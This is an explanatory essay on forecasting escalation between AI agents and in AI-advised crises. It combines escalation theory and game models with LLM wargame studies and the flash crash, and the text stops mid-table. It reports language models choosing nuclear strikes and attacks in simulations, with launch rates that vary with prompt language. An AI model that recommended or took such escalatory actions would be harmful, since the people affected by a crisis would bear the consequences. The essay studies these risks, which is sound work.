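# Forecasting escalation between AI agents and in crises where leaders take advice from AI

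## What counts as escalation, and where do AI systems come in?

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, especially an increase that crosses a line the parties consider important. Most of what scholars know about it comes from crises between states, especially during the Cold War, when a wrong step could have led to nuclear war. AI systems are a recent addition to the subject. Armed forces have begun to test them as planning aids, software agents can interact without a person in between, and researchers have put AI models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do.

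Suppose two states claim the same island. One sends a patrol boat around it, and the other deploys a frigate. The next morning the patrol boat comes back, closer to the island, and the frigate fires a warning shot across its bow. The shot hits nothing, but it crosses a *threshold*, a line between kinds of action, here between showing force and using it. The patrol and the deployment were *signals*, actions meant to tell the other side what a state is willing to do. If each response gives the other side a reason for a stronger one, the sequence is a *spiral*.

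Thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. In 1995, during an air campaign against Bosnian Serb forces, NATO planners used cruise missiles on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Likewise, the owner of the patrol boat might say that the frigate's arrival was the real step and the shot only confirmed it.

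### Kahn's ladder

An *escalation ladder* is a list of possible actions ordered from mildest to most severe. The best-known one, from the American strategist Herman Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs. Five years earlier, Kahn had written that escalation would probably run out of control. According to the magazine Prospect, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made it look possible to manage escalation step by step. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, given here as they appear in *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyist transcription on the Baloogan Campaign wiki.

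| Group | Rungs | One option in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn, formal declarations |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | A show of force |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | A large conventional war |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | A first, limited nuclear strike to send a warning |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A "harmless" nuclear strike on empty land in the enemy's home territory |
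| Military central wars | 32–38 | A slow campaign to wear down the enemy's weapons |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | "Spasm" war, with no control left |

The frigate's deployment is a show of force, rung 5. The warning shot falls around rung 8 (harassing violence) or rung 9 (dramatic military confrontation), though reasonable people could place it differently.

That looseness matters when someone reports that a crisis "reached" a certain level. Kahn put a worldwide embargo on rung 20, above a large conventional war, because an embargo is prolonged. The political scientist Kenneth Payne built a 30-option ladder on Kahn's model for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of AI in nuclear crises. His ladder puts comprehensive sanctions below a large military exercise. Kahn and Payne each used their own judgement to order the steps, and neither order is wrong.

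According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thought, not as a rigid template for every crisis. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reproduces, he described many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He thought the most important line was the one between using and not using nuclear weapons. In his view, no other limit is as clear or as easy to understand once a war has begun, and two or three uses would weaken this one for good.

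The ladder image is misleading in at least two ways. First, conflicts also spread sideways, into new places and domains. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, calls this horizontal escalation, as opposed to vertical escalation. For example, the patrol boat's owner might seize fishing vessels in a different sea. Second, climbing a ladder is deliberate, but states sometimes escalate without meaning to.

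### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a party knows that a step will or may cross a threshold and takes it anyway. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple Britain's war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war sooner than Germany had expected.

Escalation is inadvertent when an actor intends an action but not its escalatory effect. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea. Washington considered the possibility that China would intervene but dismissed it. Beijing had tried to warn against the advance, but too subtly. China then sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Chinese border provoked the intervention. Later work in Chinese records suggests that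 the line Beijing cared about was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

Accidental escalation starts with something nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. A threat can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because the party taking it doesn't know it is escalating and needs information instead. Preventing accidents takes training, reliable equipment and clear orders. Analysts disagree about how much weight the two unintended kinds deserve. According to a commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies, incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars are rare, since few wars in history have broken out without policymakers'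 authorization. Even if that is right, unintended escalation short of war could still be common.

The three kinds of escalation can be applied to AI systems without a theory of machine minds. If a system picks an option described in its instructions as stronger, the step counts as deliberate here. If it picks an option that crosses a line not mentioned in its instructions, the step is inadvertent. If the action carried out differs from the one it picked, the step is an accident. Payne built such accidents into the simulation. When a player chose an action at the nuclear levels, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher, and only the player affected would know.

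### Who chooses the move

Evidence about AI and escalation comes from three settings, which differ above all in who picks the action.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps. When AI agents react to each other directly, software both chooses the actions and carries them out. For example, two companies might use network-defence agents that are allowed to block or probe traffic that looks hostile. One agent blocks an address, and the other classifies the block as an attack and blocks a whole range of addresses, without any employee approving either step. These actions have real effects, and the software's permissions determine which actions are possible.

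In a wargame, a structured simulation of a conflict, a language model can play a nation. The model chooses from a list of actions that researchers wrote, and the researchers' rules determine what follows. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences each day.

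In an AI-advised crisis, humans make the decisions and AI supplies assessments, options or recommendations. Militaries are closest to this setting. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 press report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for planning in a simulated conflict. They think AI is more likely to advise than to act autonomously, and that advising seems safer. But they also warn that officials may come to rely on the advice so heavily that they follow it with little thought, which would effectively let the AI make the decisions.

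A result from one setting may not hold in another. If a model recommends a strike in four wargame runs out of ten, that rate is not a reliable estimate of how often a president advised by the model would strike. The president might strike less often, after rejecting the advice, asking again, or waiting a day, or more often, because the advice raised an option nobody in the room had considered. Network-defence agents have a different job from a model playing a head of state, work much faster, and may face an opponent built by another company, whereas all eight nations in Rivera and colleagues' game ran on the same model. Rivera and colleagues themselves caution against predicting real behaviour from such games.

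The label on an experiment also doesn't settle which setting it belongs to. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) addressed nine models as "strategic advisor" to a nuclear-armed country, but no human weighed their advice. Touchent treated each model's answer as the move itself and counted it as a launch or as restraint, which makes this wargame evidence. Touchent framed the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch.

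### Prompts, temperature and training on human feedback

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of one). To produce an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats. In a wargame, a "decision" to blockade a port is text produced this way, which the game's software treats as a move.

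The *prompt* is the text the model starts from. In Rivera and colleagues' game, it was the model's only source of information about the particular crisis. It contained a statement that the model made military and foreign-policy decisions for a nation, descriptions of all eight nations, a list of the actions, the history so far, and a request for a short piece of private reasoning before the moves. It did not mention that the world was simulated.

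Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the model's side is already winning and its opponent cannot retaliate, so a nuclear strike is safe but pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs with an English prompt and in none of 30 with a Japanese translation. When Touchent kept the English prompt and added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English, launches rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction asked for reasoning in Japanese instead, launches fell to 37%. The rest of the prompt was in English both times, so a faulty translation can't explain the difference. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, so the sensitivity to language depends on the model.

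A launch rate of 40% also means that the same text led to a launch 12 times and to restraint 18 times. A *run* is one complete repetition under the same settings, and runs differ because the software draws each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives option $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

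$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Say there are only two options, "hold" with a score of 2 and "fire" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the model fires about 12% of the time. At 0.5 it fires about 2% of the time, and at 2 about 27%. At zero the software simply takes the highest-scoring piece every time. (Real answers consist of many such draws in a row, so an early difference can grow.)

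Lowering the temperature therefore helps, but only up to a point. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, repeatedly asked five models of that period to advise a US president in a crisis over Taiwan. Given the same prompt twice, GPT-4 once recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel, and once recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and permitting the use of flares and sound cannon against militia boats. The models' answers still differed in substance at a temperature of 0.2, and also at zero when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Officials in a real crisis would be unlikely to word a question the same way twice.

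Developers usually add a further stage, *training on human feedback*. People judge a model's answers, and the training makes the kind they preferred more probable. Rivera and colleagues included one model without this stage, the base version of GPT-4. In the scenario with no initial conflict, about 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2% or less for the four models trained on feedback. The base model was also worse at following instructions and saw a shortened history, so the missing training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that it's hard to treat language models as one kind of player.

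### What a forecast can be about

Because "Will this escalate?" is too vague to score, forecasters predict one of four more specific things: the next move, the highest level the crisis will reach, whether it will cross a given threshold, or when it will cross it.

Payne had the models forecast their opponent's next move on every turn. Each option had a hidden value, from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (strategic nuclear war), and the forecasts of Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate of the three models, were off by 85 points on average. Whether that is good depends on where the error falls on the escalation ladder. Near the bottom, 87 points separate a formal diplomatic protest from air strikes deep inside the opponent's territory. Between limited nuclear use (450) and a final nuclear warning (950), neighbouring rungs are 100 to 150 points apart, so an 85-point error is less than one rung.

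The highest level reached in a game doesn't show what a model intended. GPT-5.2 twice ended up at 1000 in Payne's games after choosing 950 in one case and 725 in the other, because accidents raised the level. Averages are a poor substitute because they can hide how often a model takes the most severe actions. Rivera and colleagues gave every action a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and reported a mean for each model. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 and the base version of GPT-4 averaged 19.1, but the base model took about 20 nuclear actions per run, compared with about one for GPT-3.5.

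Forecasts about whether a crisis will cross a threshold are easy to score because the answer is yes or no, but a high score can look more impressive than it is. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of Payne's 21 games, so someone with no insight could have been right 95% of the time by predicting nuclear use in every game. Predicting no nuclear use in every real crisis since 1945 would have been right every time. Any forecast has to do better than a guess based on the *base rate*, the frequency of the event across all comparable cases.

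A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, and the number of turns alone doesn't show how much time that is. Each turn in Rivera and colleagues' game represents a day, which is long enough for a government to call a meeting, but two network-defence agents could get through five turns in under a second.

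## Why does one side's move provoke the other's?

Suppose neither government in the island dispute wants more than it already has. The first government can't be sure of the second's intentions, so it sends a patrol boat as a precaution. The second sees an armed vessel near an island it claims and sends the frigate, also as a precaution. Each side now faces more weapons than before, and neither is safer.

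Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. This problem is called the *security dilemma*, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the idea its best-known form. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) explains how the dilemma can lead states with compatible goals into competition and war. This can happen even when no state is greedy or irrational.

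Jervis argued that two things determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first. The other is whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A frigate, unlike a coastal fort, can be used to seize an island as well as to guard one.

A greater offensive advantage may not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare first falls and then rises again, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle.

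### Is the opponent afraid or ambitious?

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) contrasts two accounts of how wars start. In the *spiral model*, the opponent is afraid, so threats confirm its fears and make it arm further, while concessions can calm it. In the *deterrence model*, the opponent is ambitious and doubts that anyone will stop it, so concessions confirm those doubts, while a firm threat can hold it back. The usual examples are 1914 for the spiral model and the appeasement of Hitler in 1938 for the deterrence model.

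A government that picks the wrong model makes things worse, so it needs evidence about the opponent. The opponent's own statements are of little use, because an ambitious state would also claim to be afraid. Its weapons are more informative, provided that defensive ones look different: a state that could have bought forts and bought landing craft instead has revealed something. It also helps to know whether its demands grew after someone met them, and whether it passed up earlier chances to take territory cheaply. Finally, a government can make a small concession that it can take back. A frightened opponent has a reason to return the favour, and an ambitious one has a reason to pocket it. (Even this test can fail. An ambitious state might return small favours in the hope of larger ones, and a frightened one might suspect a trick.)

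Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes three sources of spirals, each of which needs a different solution. The security dilemma is only one of them, so seeing a spiral isn't enough to identify its cause.

Past crises offer some evidence on when restraint works. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. The researchers split the opening of each crisis into the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response, and coded each step as violent or non-violent. Defenders were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger had a large military budget or many alliances. The researchers' explanation is that nobody mistakes a strong state's restraint for weakness. In October 2002, for example, an American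 delegation accused North Korea of acquiring technology for nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it the next day. But strong challengers could still meet a violent response, as when Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly entered its airspace in 2015.

Challengers with good human-rights records were also more likely to answer restraint with restraint, perhaps because their citizens expected it. The same was true of states with an ally that had many other allies, since such an ally doesn't want one reckless partner to drag it into a war.

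Beardsley and colleagues found that restraint worked better when the restrained side had less at stake, the opposite of what they had expected. They also found that violence was more likely to provoke violence when the stakes were low. They call this finding speculative. Their explanation is that shooting back seems safe when total war is inconceivable, as in many border clashes. If so, a sharp blow meant to shock the opponent into backing down is least promising in a minor dispute.

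I would not rely heavily on any one of these patterns. The data confirmed only 5 of the 18 hypotheses, and states choose their opening moves with a particular opponent in mind, so if a state that usually opens with threats tried restraint, it might get a different response than the states that chose restraint did.

### Richardson's equations

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described the arms race between two countries with a pair of equations. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, they are

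$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of armament at time $t$, and $dx/dt$ and $dy/dt$ are the rates at which those levels change. The positive constants $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The positive constants $a$ and $b$ measure the "fatigue and expense" that hold each country back. The terms $g$ and $h$ represent the grievances each country has regardless of weapons, and a negative value represents goodwill.

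The race settles at a steady level if

$$ab > kl$$

One extra unit of weapons in the second country raises the first country's resting level by $k/a$. Each unit the first country adds raises the second country's resting level by $l/b$, so one round of reactions multiplies the original unit by $kl/ab$. The disturbance dies out if $kl/ab$ is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1.

So one country reacting strongly isn't enough to cause a runaway race. Suppose $a$, $b$, $g$ and $h$ all equal 1, and the first country reacts strongly ($k = 2$) but the second weakly ($l = 0.3$). Then $kl$ is 0.6, which is less than 1, so the two settle at levels of 7.5 and 3.25.

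Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson never said exactly what the variables in his equations stand for. This made the equations easy to apply in many settings, but hard to test against real arms races. Anyone testing them must first decide whether $x$ is, say, yearly spending or the total stock of weapons, and a poor fit might result from that choice rather than from a flaw in the equations. They are better used for reasoning about feedback than for forecasting.

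A simpler version shows the same threshold without calculus. Two players move in rounds. Each sets its next level of hostility at $r$ times the other's last level, plus 1:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,y_n + 1, \qquad y_{n+1} = r\,x_n + 1$$

The factor $r$ is the strength of the response, and the 1 is a standing grievance. If both players start at zero, their levels are always equal:

| Round | Level when r = 0.8 | Level when r = 1.1 |
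|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1,163.9 |

At $r = 0.8$ both players settle at 5, because $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$, and they do so whatever level they start from. At $r = 1.1$ they cannot settle at any level above zero, and the levels grow without limit. Yet after two rounds the players in the two columns are at 1.8 and 2.1, a difference that an observer of a real crisis could easily miss.

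### One misread move

In Richardson's equations, each side sees the other's level correctly, but real governments often don't. The standard way to study such errors is the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

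*Tit-for-tat* is a simple strategy for this game. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won a well-known computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. But suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have one misunderstanding.

| Round | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both start peacefully |
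| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | A misreads B's move as a defection |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B retaliates, while A copies B's cooperation |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | A retaliates again |

From here the players take turns punishing each other, and each sees its own defections as fair replies. Their average score drops from 3 to 2.5. Only another error can end the pattern, but it might instead make both defect every time. Over a very long game with occasional random errors, they average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose each move by flipping a coin. In terms of the previous model, tit-for-tat has an $r$ of 1 because it returns exactly what it receives, so an error neither fades nor grows.

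*Generosity* breaks the cycle by bringing the response below 1. Suppose each player forgives a defection one time in three. After a misreading, there will be two retaliations on average before somebody forgives, and then both players cooperate again. A hostile player can exploit this generosity, but one who always defects still averages only 2.33 points, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If players forgave more often than one time in three, some patterns of defection would earn more than steady cooperation.

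A second remedy is *contrition*. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the punishment and doesn't hit back, so the quarrel ends after one retaliation. Players who defect on purpose can't exploit this. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster against players who had.

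However, Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, and contrition requires a player to know that the error was its own. The accidents in Payne's nuclear simulation were errors of this kind, since the affected player knew about them. The misreading in the table is different, because B did nothing wrong in round 2 and A believes that B started it. Generosity still works there because it doesn't require anyone to know who is to blame.

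In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for improving relations that are already bad. One side makes a small concession without waiting for a deal and invites the other to respond. If the other side does, the first takes a bigger step; if not, it can withdraw the concession without losing much. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, President Kennedy's halt to nuclear tests worked like this. The Soviet Union reciprocated, which led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The two sides also made matching cuts in the production of nuclear material, in defence budgets and in front-line troops in Central Europe. This is one case, though, and it came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders had other reasons to want calmer relations.

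The arithmetic above suggests why Osgood wanted a series of steps. At $r = 0.8$, a single concession lowers hostility for a few rounds, and then both sides drift back to 5. To keep hostility lower, they have to weaken their responses or reduce the grievance.

### Why would rational parties fight?

The players described so far do little calculating. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why parties who do calculate would ever go to war. War harms both sides, so there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

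Say the waters around the island are worth 100 to each country, and the two can divide them. The first country has a 60% chance of winning all of them in a war, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second, on average. Any deal that gives the first country between 50 and 70 leaves the second with between 30 and 50, so both do better than they would by fighting.

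Fearon's first explanation is private information. Suppose the first country has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80%. It won't accept less than 70. The second country has secrets too, puts its own chance at 60%, and won't accept less than 50. Together they demand 120 out of 100. They could compare notes, but both would gain by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other. (This is why states resort to costly signals, which a bluffer could not afford to send.)

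The second explanation is an inability to commit. In this case neither country has secrets, but the second is building a navy, and by next year the first country's chance of winning will have dropped from 60% to 30%. War would then be worth 60 to the second country, so it would concede at most 40. If next year's division will last, the first country does better by fighting now, which is worth 50 to it. The second country would be willing to promise it 55 to avoid that war, but nothing would force the second country to keep its promise next year unless it had found a way to make the promise binding.

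Some scholars add a third explanation, that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a holy city or a throne. Powell (2006) argues that this is really a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser could go to war anyway.

Better intelligence helps when the obstacle is private information, but not when a country correctly foresees its own decline. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when states race to build AI far beyond human ability, both problems, but especially the second, create a significant risk that a rival will attack the leader before it succeeds.

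### How often do real crises turn violent?

The main source on this is the International Crisis Behavior Project, whose *Version 16* covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. A situation counts as a crisis only if it leads a country's leaders to perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a heightened chance of military hostilities.

Beardsley and colleagues, who used these data, don't give an overall rate of violence or of full war, but one of their counts gives a minimum for violence. In 36 of their 300 crises (12%), all three opening steps were violent even though the parties perceived only a low threat. The share with any violence must be higher, because this count leaves out all high-threat crises and those with only one or two violent steps. The 12% is not a rate of war, since many of these cases were local border clashes.

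Any such rate also depends on which cases are counted. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) lists 86 "near crises" between 1918 and 2015, in which leaders perceived a threat and limited time to respond but no heightened chance of fighting. They include the Soviet downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and of a Korean airliner in 1983. The crisis data for the same years contain 476 cases. Adding the near crises would raise the total to 562 without adding any wars, so the share of cases ending in war would fall by about 15%.

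The choice of total also matters when judging AI. Wargames that begin with two armies facing each other should be compared with crises, while those that begin without a conflict, like one scenario in Rivera and colleagues' game, should be compared with ordinary relations between states, in which violence is far rarer.

### What this predicts for AI agents

Whether AI agents behave like the players in these models is a question for experiments, but the models do give them something to test.

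The first prediction is that two agents will settle down if the product of their response factors is below 1 and escalate if it is above 1. Two booksellers' pricing programs once escalated in this way. A developer could estimate an agent's factor before it meets an opponent by presenting it with provocations of different sizes and recording its responses. Agents limited to a fixed list of actions can't escalate forever, so a pair whose product is above 1 should end up near the most severe actions on the list.

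Errors should do the most lasting damage between agents that reciprocate strictly. To test this, researchers could insert one false report of an attack into a peaceful game and count the rounds until both agents cooperate again. Generous agents should recover within a few rounds. Contrite agents should recover from their own mistakes if they have an accurate record of what they did, but not from false reports about the other side.

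In these models, speed affects when escalation happens but not whether it does. With $r = 1.1$, hostility passes 1,100 by round 50, which takes seven weeks at one round a day and five seconds at ten rounds a second. Slowing the agents down would therefore give people time to intervene, but it would not make an unstable pair stable. Speed could also make attacking easier than defending, if a fast first strike can succeed before the other side reacts. Jervis's argument would then apply.

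The effect of adding more parties depends on how an agent combines the threats it faces. If each of $n$ agents responds to the sum of all the others' levels, the condition for stability becomes

$$r(n-1) < 1$$

With $r = 0.2$, two agents settle at a mild 1.25, but eight agents escalate without limit, because each responds to seven others and 0.2 × 7 is 1.4, which is above 1. If each agent instead responds to the average of the others, the threshold stays at $r = 1$ however many agents there are. More agents also mean more chances for a misreading, since eight agents form 28 pairs. But Beardsley and colleagues' results suggest that allies with many commitments can restrain a state, and neither formula includes this effect.

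Finally, a known end date should make cooperation harder. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a player that cares only about its own points will defect then. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in the second-to-last round earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason back that far; they tend to cooperate for a while and defect near the end. The argument fails if there is always a chance of another round. With the points used above, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns at least as many points on average as defecting when that chance is at least two in three. Researchers can run the same game twice, once with an announced final round and once with a random ending. If the agents defect more as an announced end approaches, they are responding to the deadline as the theory predicts.

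## What happens when AI agents react to each other directly?

Two well-documented spirals between machines, from retail and finance, involved programs far simpler than a language model. Each program followed a fixed rule, so outsiders could later work out why it acted when it did.

### A $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the listings and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has archived.

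Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

which is a rise of 26.8%. Ten cycles took bordeebook's copy from about $2.2 million to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had finally looked, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

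Richardson's stability condition applies here with prices in place of weapons. The prices grew because the product of the two responses was above 1. Profnath's rule always undercut the rival, but by far too little to stop the growth. To offset the rival's 27% markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%.

Both rules probably made business sense. Profnath wanted its new copy to be slightly cheaper than any other. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither program had an upper price limit. At one cycle a day, the climb from the reset prices to the level the laboratory first saw would take about 41 days, so the spiral may have run for weeks before anyone noticed. It did little harm, because a listed price has no effect until someone pays it.

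### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated traders got into a spiral of real trades. US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon's events in a report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of it.

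The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The European debt crisis had unsettled traders all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and all the contracts were sold in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

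High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were probably the first buyers. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so once they held about 3,300 they began to sell too. Their trading raised the volume, which made the selling algorithm sell faster. The price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:45.

The 9% rule relies on heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but a contract traded twenty times adds twenty to the volume even if none of the buyers wants to keep it. At 9%, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale if it generates more than about 11 trades (1/0.09 ≈ 11.1).

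At 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with each other. In the next 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard is triggered when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price outside a preset range, which for the E-Mini was six index points either way. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executes none of them. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

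After the pause the price steadied and soon began to rise. The selling algorithm still had more than half of its contracts left and kept selling until about 2:51. So the pause worked even though the original source of pressure remained. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going on, but it was long enough for new buy orders to build up.

Pauses also contributed to a second crisis, in individual shares. After the E-Mini's plunge, many firms' trading systems halted automatically so that staff could check for bad data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each halt was prudent, but together they removed many of the buyers from the market. For some sell orders, the only bids left were placeholder quotes, which dealers post far from the real price to meet a formal obligation, and shares sold for as little as a penny. In 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades were made at prices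 at least 60% away from their starting level. After the close, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel all of these trades.

The five-second pause that calmed the market applied to all E-Mini traders at once, whereas individual firms made the harmful pauses separately. Regulators later added more pauses that apply to all traders, starting with a five-minute halt in any covered share whose price moves 10% within five minutes. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* also lists a ban on placeholder quotes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. That makes sense, because a pause helps more when the price has moved away from what the facts support than when the facts themselves have changed.

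Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it, second by second. The relationship between prices and the high-frequency traders' buying and selling had not changed. Someone who had studied these programs on ordinary days would have known how they would behave on 6 May, but could still have failed to foresee the crash.

### Could there be a flash war?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that armed forces could face the same kind of problem. Each side has a reason to automate its reactions, because a slower side may lose before it can respond. Once both do, their systems may interact in ways neither tested, and the fighting could escalate before a commander understands what started it. Scharre calls this a "flash war". In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that markets have circuit breakers but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

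The most important difference between markets and a naval conflict is that no one can stop both navies at once. All E-Mini trades go through one exchange, so its operator can halt everyone's trading. Either navy could pause its own systems, but pausing alone would leave it exposed, and a promise to pause together is hard to enforce during a fight. An exchange can also cancel trades afterward, but no one can undo a sinking. Markets also have a built-in correction because a share that becomes far too cheap attracts buyers, while nothing similar draws outsiders into a battle to calm it down.

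Other differences make a flash war less likely. A trading program can complete thousands of deals in a second, but a frigate needs hours to reach an island. Machine-speed decisions matter most where the weapons are just as fast, as in network attacks, jamming, lasers or close-range drone combat. In slower conflicts, people have time to step in, if they choose to use it. But a fast fight could set off a slow one. If an automated network attack accidentally reached computers that handle nuclear warnings, the other side might think it was preparation for a first strike.

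*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a partial substitute for the missing circuit breaker, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Rivals would accept common rules for their autonomous systems. These rules could not halt a fight in progress, but they could weaken each side's automatic responses beforehand, and in Richardson's model weaker responses make a pair stable.

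### Who strikes first?

Language models don't react according to a fixed formula that an outsider could look up, so researchers have to observe them in games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, two agents running on the same model choose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other attacks. The game ends after any attack or after ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown.

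Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, adding a third agent, announcing the ten-period limit, or letting the agents exchange public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the share of games with an attack, which Chupilkin calls a war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
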